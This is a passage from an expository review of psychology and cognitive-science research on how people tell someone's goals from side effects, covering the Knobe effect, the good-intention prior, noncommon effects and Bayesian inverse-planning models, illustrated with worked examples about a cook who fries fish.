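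The observer begins with a guess about which outcome the person is controlling. She works out how much a push would change that outcome if nobody resisted, applies the push, and measures the actual change. If the person's own actions made the change much smaller than expected, the person is probably controlling that outcome. With a gain of 9, a push that would have moved the knot by 10 units moves it by only 1. If someone rubs out a kangaroo's ear, however, it stays that way, because the volunteer has no reason to redraw it.

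This test separates goals from side effects because people act on the difference between how things are and how they want them to be. A side effect involves no such difference. The volunteer has no preferred number of ears, so losing one prompts no correction. The test also requires much less prior knowledge than the Bayesian calculation. The observer doesn't need to know the person's costs, the value of β or every option the person has, although she must think of the right outcome to disturb.

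To tell which outcome a person is controlling, an observer has to disturb one possible outcome without disturbing the others. Willett and colleagues give the example of someone in the shower who adjusts the tap whenever another person in the building uses hot water. When the hot water runs short, there is less steam, and when the person in the shower turns up the tap, the steam comes back. An observer who measured only the steam would conclude that the person was controlling it. To test that conclusion, she would have to remove the steam without cooling the water, for example by opening a window.

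Some goals fail the test because the person can't defend them. A strong demonstrator could drag the knot across the board as far as if nobody had resisted, although the volunteer still wanted it over the dot. Here the observer could look for effort instead of success. Goals that aren't worth defending are harder to detect. If smoke is worth 0.5 units to a cook and avoiding the effort of getting up to switch off a fan is worth 1, she will leave the fan on. The test can show only that she values smoke less than avoiding the effort of restoring it.

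People also defend their means. If someone nudges the volunteer's pen, the volunteer will move it back, because the pen holds the knot in place. The guarantee test from the previous section can help tell the means from the goal. If the experimenter pins the knot to the dot, a volunteer who wants only to keep it there can stop moving the pen, but one who wants to draw will carry on. Keeping the knot over the dot is itself a means to the broader goal of following the instructions, as Willett and colleagues point out. If the experimenter says that the experiment is over, the volunteer will stop caring where the knot is.

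In many cases the test is also too laborious or intrusive. Each candidate outcome has to be changed separately, and people may behave differently when they notice that someone keeps interfering. If the outcome is serious, the test may be unacceptable. To find out whether Hank, who threw the switch in the trolley problem, wanted the man on the side track dead, nobody could move the man to safety and watch whether Hank drags him back.

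Viewers of the rubber-band video had watched part of a disturbance test, in which the demonstrator pushed on the knot for half a minute and the volunteer kept putting it back. Only about one viewer in eleven named the knot as the goal. One reason may be that an outcome is easy to overlook when someone controls it successfully. The knot hardly moved, while the pen moved a lot and left a line. An observer who looks for the most noticeable result of an action may therefore choose the one the person cares about least.

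### The chairman and the word "intentionally"

Most psychological research on side effects uses written stories. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The other version is the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

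When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people who read about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the characters who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and those who helped an average of 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why people use the word "intentionally" differently in the two cases.

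Psychologists call this result the *side-effect effect* or the *Knobe effect*. The experiment tests whether people apply the word "intentionally" to an outcome that they have good reason to think was not a goal. The chairman says what his goal is, so participants don't have to infer it from his behaviour. The result therefore isn't good evidence that they mistook the harmful side effect for his goal, as in the kitchen example.

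Lau and Reisenzein (2016), in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, gave 123 German students versions of the harmful chairman story and asked separately whether he had harmed the environment intentionally and whether harming it had been his intention. 76% said yes to the first question, but only 32% to the second. So most people who call the harm intentional don't think he was trying to cause it. Still, 32% is a surprisingly large share, and it is the closest these stories come to showing that people mistake a side effect for a goal.

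In another experiment, Lau and Reisenzein gave 45 students nine stories, each in two versions. The bad outcome was a side effect in the first version and either a means to the main goal or a goal in its own right in the second. In one story, a minister of education introduces a programme that improves universities but leaves fewer places for students. In the second version, he also wants to stop student numbers from rising.

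| Question | "Yes" when the outcome was a side effect | "Yes" when it was a means or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person bring it about intentionally? | 32% | 81% |
| Was it the person's intention? | 18% | 76% |

People clearly distinguish side effects from means and goals when a story gives them the information to do so. The table also shows how much Knobe's effect varies between stories. Of the nine characters, only the chairman caused a side effect that a majority (58%) called intentional. The researchers conclude that, at least among German speakers, the effect is hard to find outside the chairman story and very similar ones.

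Other critics argue that the effect comes from the answers participants were offered. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, report that people rarely chose "intentionally" for a bad side effect when they could pick from several descriptions of what the person had done. Participants distinguished between bringing something about knowingly and bringing it about intentionally, even when the action was immoral. On this view, many of Knobe's participants chose "intentionally" because it was the only way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing.

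Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler (2022), in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, found evidence against this explanation. They asked 67 people to rank four statements about the harmful chairman. Two of the statements both said that he had harmed the environment knowingly and was to blame, but the first said that he had harmed it intentionally and the second said that he had not. Participants who wanted only to condemn him could have chosen either, but 52% ranked the first statement highest and 21% the second. In a second experiment with 250 people, ratings of the statements were nearly the same whether participants saw all four together or only one. Sytsma and colleagues also list studies that found the effect in several languages and populations, and one that found it with a set of 16 stories.

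These results are hard to reconcile with those of Guglielmo and Malle. The form of the question may be part of the reason. Each of the four statements combined a claim about intention with claims about knowledge and blame, so participants had to accept or reject the claims together.

People may also understand the question about harm differently from the question about help. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020) tested this in four experiments in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*. When a side effect was harmful, participants took the question to be whether the person had acted deliberately while knowing that harm would follow, but when it was helpful, they took it to be whether the person was deliberately helping, or why the person had acted. How participants understood the question consistently helped to explain their answers. If so, participants judge the chairman who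 harms the environment differently from the chairman who helps it because they are answering different questions.

People may have good reasons to use different standards for breaking a norm and complying with one. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe an account on which anyone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, because they have decided to disregard it. Someone who happens to comply with a norm while pursuing profit hasn't made any decision about it. This account explains the asymmetry without assuming that anyone misread the chairman's goal.

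The word "intentionally" may also have acquired a negative tone. A preliminary study of American English, *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026), examined 7,511 uses of the word in a large collection of texts. Most were in negative contexts, such as violence or deception, and fewer than 10% were in positive ones. People also write that someone "intentionally" murdered or deceived, although those verbs already imply intention. If the word does have a negative tone, "intentionally harmed" would sound natural and "intentionally helped" slightly odd, regardless of what the chairman wanted.

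Whichever of these explanations is right, answers to "Did he do it intentionally?" are poor evidence of what people think someone's goal was. A designer who used them to train a goal recogniser would label environmental damage as one of the chairman's goals, although most of the people who gave those answers probably don't believe it was.

### Assuming that people aim at the good outcome

The chairman announces his motive, which makes the observer's job unrealistically easy. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) studied what people infer when nobody tells them the motive. They first ask how people pick out a goal at all. When a student raises her hand, she signals that she wants to answer, catches the eye of the person behind her, stirs the air, and increases the number of raised hands by one. Any of these could have been her goal, but most people immediately see that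 it was to signal that she wants to answer.

Earlier theories of how infants learn to see goals don't fully explain this. One influential theory is that infants look for the outcome that an action achieves efficiently, but a single action can be an efficient way to achieve several outcomes. Levine and colleagues propose that observers also use prior knowledge about what people tend to want. They cite an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched an adult pull a cloth with a toy on it. Infants this age may think the adult wants the cloth, but they were more likely to see it as a means of getting the toy if they had previously seen the same adult reach directly for the toy. By twelve months, infants no longer need that demonstration, perhaps because they have learned that people generally want out-of-reach objects more than the cloths underneath them.

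Levine and colleagues propose that observers have a *good-intention prior*. When an action has one morally good outcome and one bad one, observers presume that the person wanted only the good one, unless they have evidence to the contrary. The 2015 trolley model needed such an assumption to match human judgements, and these experiments tested it directly.

Adults read versions of the side-track trolley story. Some participants read nothing about the man's motive for throwing the switch, while others read that he meant to save or that he meant to kill. They all then chose between two explanations for why he did it.

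| Effect of throwing the switch | What the story gave as his motive | Said he did it to save | Said it was permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one | Nothing | 59 of 60 | 72% |
| Saves five, kills one | To save the five | 53 of 54 | 78% |
| Saves five, kills one | To kill the one | 18 of 55 | 49% |
| Saves one, kills five | Nothing | 54 of 57 | 30% |
| Saves one, kills five | To save the one | 50 of 51 | 35% |
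| Saves one, kills five | To kill the five | 10 of 57 | 18% |

Participants who knew nothing about the man's motive answered almost exactly like those who had read that it was good. The version in which five people die is the stronger evidence. In the other version, observers could have inferred his motive from the numbers, because a man who wanted as many deaths as possible would have left the switch alone. When throwing the switch kills more people than it saves, observers reasoning the same way would infer malice, yet almost everyone said he had acted to save people. Only 30% thought the action was permissible, so their answers didn't simply reflect approval of him.

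Some participants also made the opposite mistake. When the story gave killing as the motive and the rescue was the side effect, 28 of 112 participants across the two versions still said that he had acted in order to save. These participants took a side effect for the goal after reading what the goal was. A likely reason is that they assumed good intentions, though some may have misread the story or refused to believe it.

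Levine and colleagues also tested children between three and six years old with a story about a squirrel. Sally puts up a gate, which stops the squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it towards another child's cookie. The experimenters asked whether Sally had made that child sad on purpose. When the story gave no motive, 66% of the children said no. That figure was 60% when Sally wanted to save the five cookies and 14% when she wanted the squirrel to eat the one cookie.

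The children therefore treated an unstated motive much like a good one. But 40% of those who had heard that Sally's motive was good still said she had made the child sad on purpose. They may have thought she wanted both outcomes, or they may have taken "on purpose" to cover harm that someone causes knowingly, as "intentionally" does in Knobe's stories. The question doesn't separate these two possibilities, so the experiment is weaker evidence about goals than the experiments with adults.

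Levine and colleagues give two reasons why the good-intention prior can make people less likely to see harm as intended, while Knobe's effect makes them more likely to call it intentional. First, their participants assumed good intentions when they had no other information about what the man intended, whereas the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Levine and colleagues cite later studies indicating that people infer some added intention from such a remark when the side effect is bad, but not when it is good. Second, the questions differ. Someone can do a thing intentionally, in the sense that it was no accident, without doing it as part of a plan to reach a goal. Knobe's effect is strong when the question is whether someone acted "intentionally", and much weaker when it is about the person's "intention", as Lau and Reisenzein also found.

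The prior may not be the same for everyone. Most of the children came from a fairly safe part of New Jersey, and Levine and colleagues note that people who see more deliberate harm might assume less goodwill. Information about a person's character could also change the prior. For example, if a known bully put up Sally's gate, observers might not assume that the bully meant well.

Even where the prior is strong, it helps only when one outcome is good and the other is bad. An observer who thinks smoky kitchens are unpleasant can use it to infer that the cook wants the fish. It gives no guidance about the rubber band, because a still knot is not morally better than a drawing of kangaroos. This may partly explain why people seem so good at interpreting trolley stories and so bad at interpreting the video. But comparing their accuracy isn't fair, because the volunteer had a real goal that viewers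 could get right or wrong, while a story that doesn't give the man's motive leaves no fact about what he wanted. The trolley experiments can show what people assume, but not whether the assumption is usually correct.

The answers also don't show how sure people were. In the story where five people die, an observer who thought there was a 51% chance that the man meant to save someone would choose the same answer as an observer who was certain. Participants had to choose either saving or killing as the man's goal, so they couldn't answer that he wanted both. The experiments therefore couldn't detect the most persistent error in the kitchen case, adding a second goal to the right one.

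## Experiments on what a person could have done instead

Assuming good intentions doesn't help when neither outcome is morally better, but an observer can still look at what the person turned down. Suppose a student could travel to Leeds by train or by coach and takes the train. Getting to Leeds can't explain why she chose the train over the coach, because both go there. If only the train has tables to work at, she may have chosen it for the table. In general, an outcome may be strong evidence of why a person chose an option if no other option would have produced it, but it is no evidence if every option would have.

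Jones and Davis (1965), in *From Acts to Dispositions*, gave the first full statement of this principle, as part of a theory of how people infer lasting traits from single actions. Effects that only the chosen option has, called its *noncommon effects*, are the most informative. But the more of them there are, the less sure an observer can be that the person was after any particular one.

The table applies the idea to the cook who fries fish every Friday.

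| What she could have done instead | Results of frying she would have had anyway | Results only frying gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Burn toast | Smoke | A fish dinner |
| Bake the fish | A fish dinner | Smoke, and less work |
| Do nothing | None | A fish dinner, and smoke |

Frying looks like a way to get dinner when the alternative is burning toast. When the alternative is baking, it looks like a way to get smoke, unless the observer also lists the work that frying saves. If the observer considers all the alternatives at once, neither dinner nor smoke is unique to frying, so the principle favours neither. The observer therefore needs a way to weigh the comparisons against one another.

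### Newtson's test

The psychologist D. Newtson ran the first experimental test of the principle in 1974. Jern, Lucas and Kemp describe and repeat his design in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017). Newtson's participants read about two people who each chose to babysit for a professor on a Friday night instead of going to the beach with fraternity brothers or filling in for a friend at the library. In one pair, the first person would please the professor and also have time to study while babysitting, but the second would only please the professor. Participants thought the second person was more ingratiating. They also drew a stronger conclusion about someone who had given up more to babysit.

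These two tendencies can conflict. Suppose Lee picks a bag containing sweets X and A, and passes up a bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel picks a bag containing only X, and passes up a bag with C and another with E. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests that he likes X more than Rachel does. But Rachel can only have wanted her bag for X, which suggests the opposite. Newtson found that people in cases like this judge that Rachel likes X more, and he couldn't explain why. Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, note that he and others saw no logical reason for chosen effects to count for more than forgone ones.

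Jern and colleagues repeated all six of Newtson's comparisons with sweets and added two of their own, with 20 participants for each. Every result went in the same direction as his, including the preference for Rachel.

### A model that weighs the alternatives

Jern and colleagues explain these judgements with *inverse decision-making*, which is inverse planning applied to a single choice. The utility of a bag is the sum of the utilities of the sweets in it, and the person picks a bag by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The observer starts with a prior for how much each sweet is worth to the person and updates it with Bayes' rule.

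The principle of noncommon effects follows from the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of choosing a bag is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the bags. If every bag contains X, the value of X multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels out. The probability of each choice is then the same whatever X is worth to the person, so the observer can't learn how much she values X from the bag she picks.

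In a worked example, each sweet has a 40% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worth 1. Before seeing any choice, the observer therefore expects X to be worth 1.40.

| Bag chosen | Bags passed up | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | One with X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | One with B | 1.45 |
| X | One with A | 1.51 |
| X | One with A, one with B | 1.56 |

Rachel's choice has the same form as the last row, so the observer expects X to be worth 1.56 to her. The same calculation for Lee gives 1.54. The difference is tiny, but it is in the same direction as people's judgements. If X is worth 2 to Rachel, neither of the other bags can be worth more to her. Lee might like X just as much and still get more from B and C, so his choice is a less reliable sign that he likes X.

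In the main experiment, 85 students ranked 47 cards, each showing one choice, by how strongly the choice suggested a preference for X. The items were sweets for about half of the students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the others, who ranked how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. Jern and colleagues compared the average rankings with four measures calculated from the model. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

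| Measure used to rank the cards | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of X after the choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite after the choice | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the choice if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How improbable the choice was overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Someone who ranked the cards by how probable the choice is if X is the favourite would ignore how probable it is if the person likes something else. An observer who reasons this way about the cook will decide that she fries because she wants smoke. Ranking by this probability would put the cards where the person was offered only one bag at the top, since she was certain to take it, but the students put them at the bottom. So people don't seem to make this mistake when they can see all the options.

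Simple rules of thumb might also explain the close fit. Jern and colleagues therefore tried predicting the rankings from ten cues, such as the number of items the person passed up, and chose the weights that fitted best. With sweets, all ten cues combined did worse than inverse decision-making, which had no weights to adjust. With shocks, two cues were enough to do better, and a single cue was enough for 21 of 39 students. On cards left out of the fitting, the cues no longer did better, although the best version came close, with a correlation of 0.88 against 0.90 for inverse decision-making. The students also agreed with one another less about shocks than about sweets. Side effects are often unpleasant, so people may reason about them less systematically than the very good results with sweets suggest.

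People seem to realise that unpleasant outcomes change what a choice reveals. Taking one sweet when you could have had three suggests that you really like that sweet, but taking one shock instead of three reveals little, because anyone would do that. Taking two shocks when you could have had one suggests that you don't mind them much. Jern and Kemp tested comparisons like these with 320 people and found that the participants' inferences changed systematically when shocks replaced sweets.

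The card experiment left out the most useful comparison for the kitchen example. Frying gives the cook dinner and smoke, and baking gives her only dinner, so the equivalent card would show someone choosing X and A over A alone. Jern and colleagues excluded such cards because the larger bag is obviously better if every sweet is welcome. Their prior for sweets gives X only about a 2% chance of being unwelcome. But someone watching the cook needs to find out whether the smoke is welcome. The participants judged how much someone liked X, which is easier than deciding whether she wanted it at all.

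### Infants and the cost of an action

Infants may take alternatives into account before they can say much. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. They copied this action more often when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. One interpretation is that the infants saw that an adult with free hands had an easier option, and inferred that she must have had a reason to use her head.

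Later researchers have suggested explanations that don't involve comparing options. The blanket may have distracted the infants from what the adult did with her head. Or infants may copy only what they can match with their own bodies, and they need to put their hands on the table to lean forward. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that infants consider what the adult could have done instead.

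Infants also distinguish between results that an adult meant to produce and results that she didn't. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed infants aged 14 to 18 months an adult who did some things to a toy on purpose, saying "There!", and others by accident, saying "Woops!" The infants copied the intended actions more often. However, the adult told them with her voice which actions were accidents, and a cook who expects the smoke won't say "Woops!" when it appears, because nothing has gone wrong.

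*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants use effort as evidence of what someone wants. The infants watched an animated character jump over a low barrier to reach a square but turn back from a medium barrier. It also jumped over a medium barrier to reach a triangle but turned back from a tall barrier. The character then stood between the two shapes on level ground and went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so if they had worked out that the character valued the triangle more, they should look longer when it went to the square.

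| What made the trip costly | Infants | Looking time when it chose the square | Looking time when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The character had reached both shapes equally often and pursued them for equally long, so the infants couldn't have relied on either cue. The evidence from each experiment is fairly modest, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, and the researchers hadn't predicted the direction of the first result. But all three results were in the same direction, even though the effort took a different physical form each time.

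The refusals are also informative, because a character that clears the medium barrier and turns back from the tall one must value the triangle at more than the effort of the first jump and less than the effort of the second. But only one outcome was at stake on each trip, so the infants never had to separate a goal from a side effect.

### When the movement itself looks like the goal

Sometimes a person passes up an easier way of getting every outcome an observer can think of, like the adult who touched the lamp with her forehead when her hands were free. The observer could decide that she is behaving irrationally, or that she wants the movement itself. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied when adults reach the second conclusion.

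In the first experiment, a cartoon character called Tim jumped, slid left, jumped, slid right, and so on. In one version, coloured balls and boxes made it look as if he was sorting the balls by colour, and all 26 viewers said this was his intention. In the other version, he made the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of 102 viewers said his intention was simply to move like that. Another 33 supplied a goal outside the movement, such as reaching for something they couldn't see. Viewers' predictions fitted their answers. Of the 43 who had named only the movement as the goal, 36 expected the pattern to continue, compared with 15 of the 26 who had named only an outside goal, which is about what guessing would produce.

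Viewers see a movement as its own goal only if it looks intentional and is an inefficient way of achieving anything else. When Tim moved by himself, 14 of 30 viewers called the movement his goal, but none of 30 did when a machine pushed him through the same path while he slept. When Tim carried a star straight towards a box marked with a star, none of 30 viewers thought he was moving for the sake of moving, compared with 10 of 30 when he jumped towards the box and then back to where he had started.

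Schachner and Carey offer a Bayesian explanation. Any movement fits some goal of the form "move exactly like that". There are so many of these goals that each must start with a very low probability, so an observer will settle on one only if goals outside the movement itself explain it badly. This is a sensible way to recognise dancing, but an observer who hasn't thought of the true goal may mistake the means for the goal. Some viewers of the rubber-band video may have done this when they said the volunteer was trying to move in the opposite direction to the demonstrator. They hadn't noticed the knot, so they had no other explanation for the movements.

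### Options that the observer or the person overlooks

Participants in the choice experiments could see all the options. In ordinary life, observers have to work out what someone could have done, and the kitchen calculation showed that leaving out one option can hide the difference between a goal and a side effect. Even when everything relevant is in view, people may miss options that involve several steps.

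Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, gave 47 adults in Japan nine puzzles in which an agent walks around a grid collecting coloured parts to build a product. The grid contains several copies of each part, so the agent can build the same product by many routes. Participants saw the beginning of the agent's path and rated how likely the agent was to be building each of four products.

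Standard inverse planning compares the agent's path with every route it might have taken, so a product is judged less likely to be the goal if the agent ignored a shorter route to it. The resulting probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. Nakahashi and Yamada's own model, which gives extra weight to plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far, reached 0.92. The standard model also matched people's ratings less well when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, which leaves more plans open, while Nakahashi and Yamada's model showed no clear decline.

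People therefore seem to give little weight to a better route the agent passed up if they would have to search for it themselves. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the puzzles so that the two models would favour different products, which probably makes the gap between the models larger than it would be in everyday scenes. They also used only one type of task, and the standard model described some participants better. But the result limits how far we can generalise from the sweets experiment, where the alternatives were printed on a card.

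The person may overlook options too. According to Jones and Davis, an observer can't conclude that someone intended an effect without first believing that she knew her action would have it. The same should apply to the effects she gave up. If the cook has never thought of baking fish, she didn't reject a smokeless dinner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add that people plan imperfectly and that their choices can be inconsistent over time. A cook might sincerely prefer to bake fish next Friday, then fry it when Friday comes because she is hungry.

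In other cases, someone else has removed the options. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked people to estimate a speaker's true opinion, and varied whether the speaker had chosen a side or been assigned one. They expected the speaker's choice to matter more when few people would take that side, and all three experiments supported this, with varying strength. Even so, people often give too little weight to such constraints and credit a speaker with an opinion that someone else picked.

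An observer can also count too many options. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their model has this problem and illustrate it with a standard example from economics. A commuter drives to work when she could have taken a red bus or a blue bus. The model infers a stronger preference for driving than it would if there were only a red bus, although the colour of the bus makes no difference to her. Similarly, an observer who lists baking on the top shelf and baking on the bottom shelf as separate options will overestimate what the cook gave up by frying.

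### Side effects that are cheaper to accept, and habits

Even an observer who knows every option can misread a choice if avoiding the side effect takes effort. In the kitchen example, baking takes one more unit of work than frying, so a cook who always took the better option would still fry if she disliked the smoke by less than 1. Her choice shows only that smoke is worth more than −1 to her, so she may dislike it slightly, not care about it, or love it.

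To find out whether she wants the smoke, the observer would have to see her put in extra effort for it, as Liu and colleagues' character did for the triangle. Suppose frying and baking are her only options, β is 1, and frying is now one unit more work than baking. A cook who wants only dinner will fry 27% of the time, and a cook who also values smoke at 5 will fry 98% of the time. A single fried dinner then favours "wants both" over "wants only dinner" by about 3.7 to 1. With the original effort levels, when frying is easier, the ratio is only about 1.4 to 1.

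Habit causes a different problem, because a person who acts from habit may not be comparing anything. Jern and colleagues found that participants thought someone who had chosen the bag with X three times liked X more than someone who had chosen it once. In a further experiment, 30 participants also took repeated identical choices as stronger evidence. This is reasonable if each choice is a fresh decision with some randomness, which the model assumes when it multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices. But if the cook weighed up frying and baking once, years ago, and has fried ever since without thinking about it, five fried dinners are evidence of only one decision. The odds that she wants smoke as well as dinner should then stay at about 1.4 to 1, whereas an observer who counts every Friday would put them at about 5 to 1.

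## Model comparisons that add the person's beliefs

A cook chooses between frying and baking according to what she thinks each will do. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that she is right. The first experiments that compared inverse planning with human judgement made the same assumption.

### Mazes in which the agent knows the way

In one of their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three places. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped before the alien arrived, and viewers rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In a second experiment, viewers saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make several complete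 trips and predicted its route from a new starting place.

The researchers compared these judgements with four models. The first assumes the alien has a single fixed goal, the second allows it to change goals, and the third allows it to visit a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that ignores planning and picks the letter the alien moved towards in its latest step. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers.

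| Model | Goal partway along a path | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning reached a correlation of 0.97, but the rule of thumb reached 0.96 on the same task, so the high correlation alone is not strong evidence for inverse planning. All four models make similar predictions on most paths, but they differ when the alien walks around a wall that has a gap in it. Viewers then thought B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb doesn't predict this because it ignores where the alien could have gone earlier.

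In the first two experiments, viewers could choose only among the three letters, and every letter was somewhere an alien might want to go. The models also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. Nobody could pick an outcome that the alien produced without wanting it, so we can't learn from these results how often people or models mistake a side effect for a goal.

The third experiment comes closer. In some conditions, a wall forced the alien to pass through the same square on every trip. Participants mostly didn't conclude that it wanted to visit that square, as an observer who only counted its visits might. When they had to predict whether the alien would take a direct route from a new starting place or a detour through the square, they favoured the direct route. They expected the detour only if the alien had earlier gone out of its way to pass through the square.

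The subgoal model gives the same answers. It starts with a low probability that any given square is a subgoal, and a trip that the wall explains changes that probability little. A repeated detour raises it more, because the detour is much harder to explain without the subgoal. Still, people suspected a subgoal slightly more when the wall funnelled every trip through one square than when the trips had no square in common, even though they could see that the wall was the cause.

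### Food trucks behind a building

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a model of how people work out someone's beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later reported the main test of the model.

In their example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

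Most observers infer that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck isn't in the scene. If we assumed that he knew where the trucks were, we would have to treat his walk as a random error and conclude only that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. Similarly, if we assumed that someone who walked to a closed café knew it was closed, we would wrongly conclude that they wanted a walk.

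The model avoids this by treating what the student sees and believes as further unknowns. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first term on the right is the usual likelihood, except that the student now plans according to what he believes. The second describes how he revises his belief after looking, the third describes what he can see from where he stands, and the last is the prior. The second and third terms matter most for telling goals from side effects, because they tie his beliefs to what he can see and not just to what he chooses. For example, once he has turned the corner, he knows what is parked there, regardless of what he wants for lunch.

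In the first experiment, 16 people watched scenes like this and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 scenes. In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts were without seeing them. They knew the student's order of preference and that his two favourites might be closed. If he looked at the northern spot, went to the western one and then came back north, they inferred that his second choice was in the north and that his favourite was in the west but closed.

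The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a set of cues based only on how the student moved. These are the correlations with people's answers:

| Model | What he likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| His beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
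| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The −0.02 figure is the most striking but the least informative, since a model in which beliefs are always true cannot represent a false one. The result for desires is better evidence because adding beliefs raised that correlation from 0.72 to 0.91, even though the question was only about what the student liked.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the movement cues predicted people's answers about belief as well as the full model did, although they needed five weights fitted to those answers and predicted desires badly. Second, the 73 scenes fall into just seven types. The full model predicted the differences in desire between types very well, but its predictions of differences within a type had almost no relation to people's ratings. The 0.91 therefore reflects fewer independent successes than the number of scenes suggests.

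The student was wrong about where the trucks were, but he knew what his actions would do. When he walked round the building, only what he saw there surprised him. The cook who doesn't know that her frying affects the neighbour's washing has made a different kind of mistake, about cause and effect.

### The cook who doesn't know about the smoke

In the original kitchen calculation, the cook knew that frying made smoke. Suppose instead that the smoke leaves through a vent on the far side of the building and she doesn't know about it, though she does know that burnt toast makes smoke. If she wants both dinner and smoke, she now expects frying to give her only dinner, so she values frying at 3 instead of 8.

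| What she wants | Knows that frying makes smoke? | Fry | Bake | Burn toast | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner only | Yes or no | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Dinner and smoke | Yes | 0.98 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Dinner and smoke | No | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

A cook who wants both and doesn't know about the smoke will usually burn toast. If the observer is certain that she doesn't know, each fried dinner therefore favours "dinner only" over "wants both" by about 2.9 to 1. After five fried dinners, the odds are about 200 to 1 for "dinner only", whereas the original calculation gave 5.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Adding beliefs can therefore reverse the error when the person can't foresee the side effect.

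The observer usually has to infer what the cook knows as well. Suppose the observer is 90% sure that she doesn't know. If she wants both, the probability that she fries is then 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.32. A single fried dinner still favours "dinner only", by about 2.2 to 1.

But seeing more dinners makes the inference worse. The next table shows how the observer's probabilities change if the two goals start out equally likely and the cook fries every Friday without learning about the smoke.

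| Fried dinners seen | Dinner only, doesn't know | Dinner only, knows | Wants both, doesn't know | Wants both, knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 62% | 7% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 58% | 6% | under 1% | 35% |
| 10 | 22% | 2% | under 1% | 75% |

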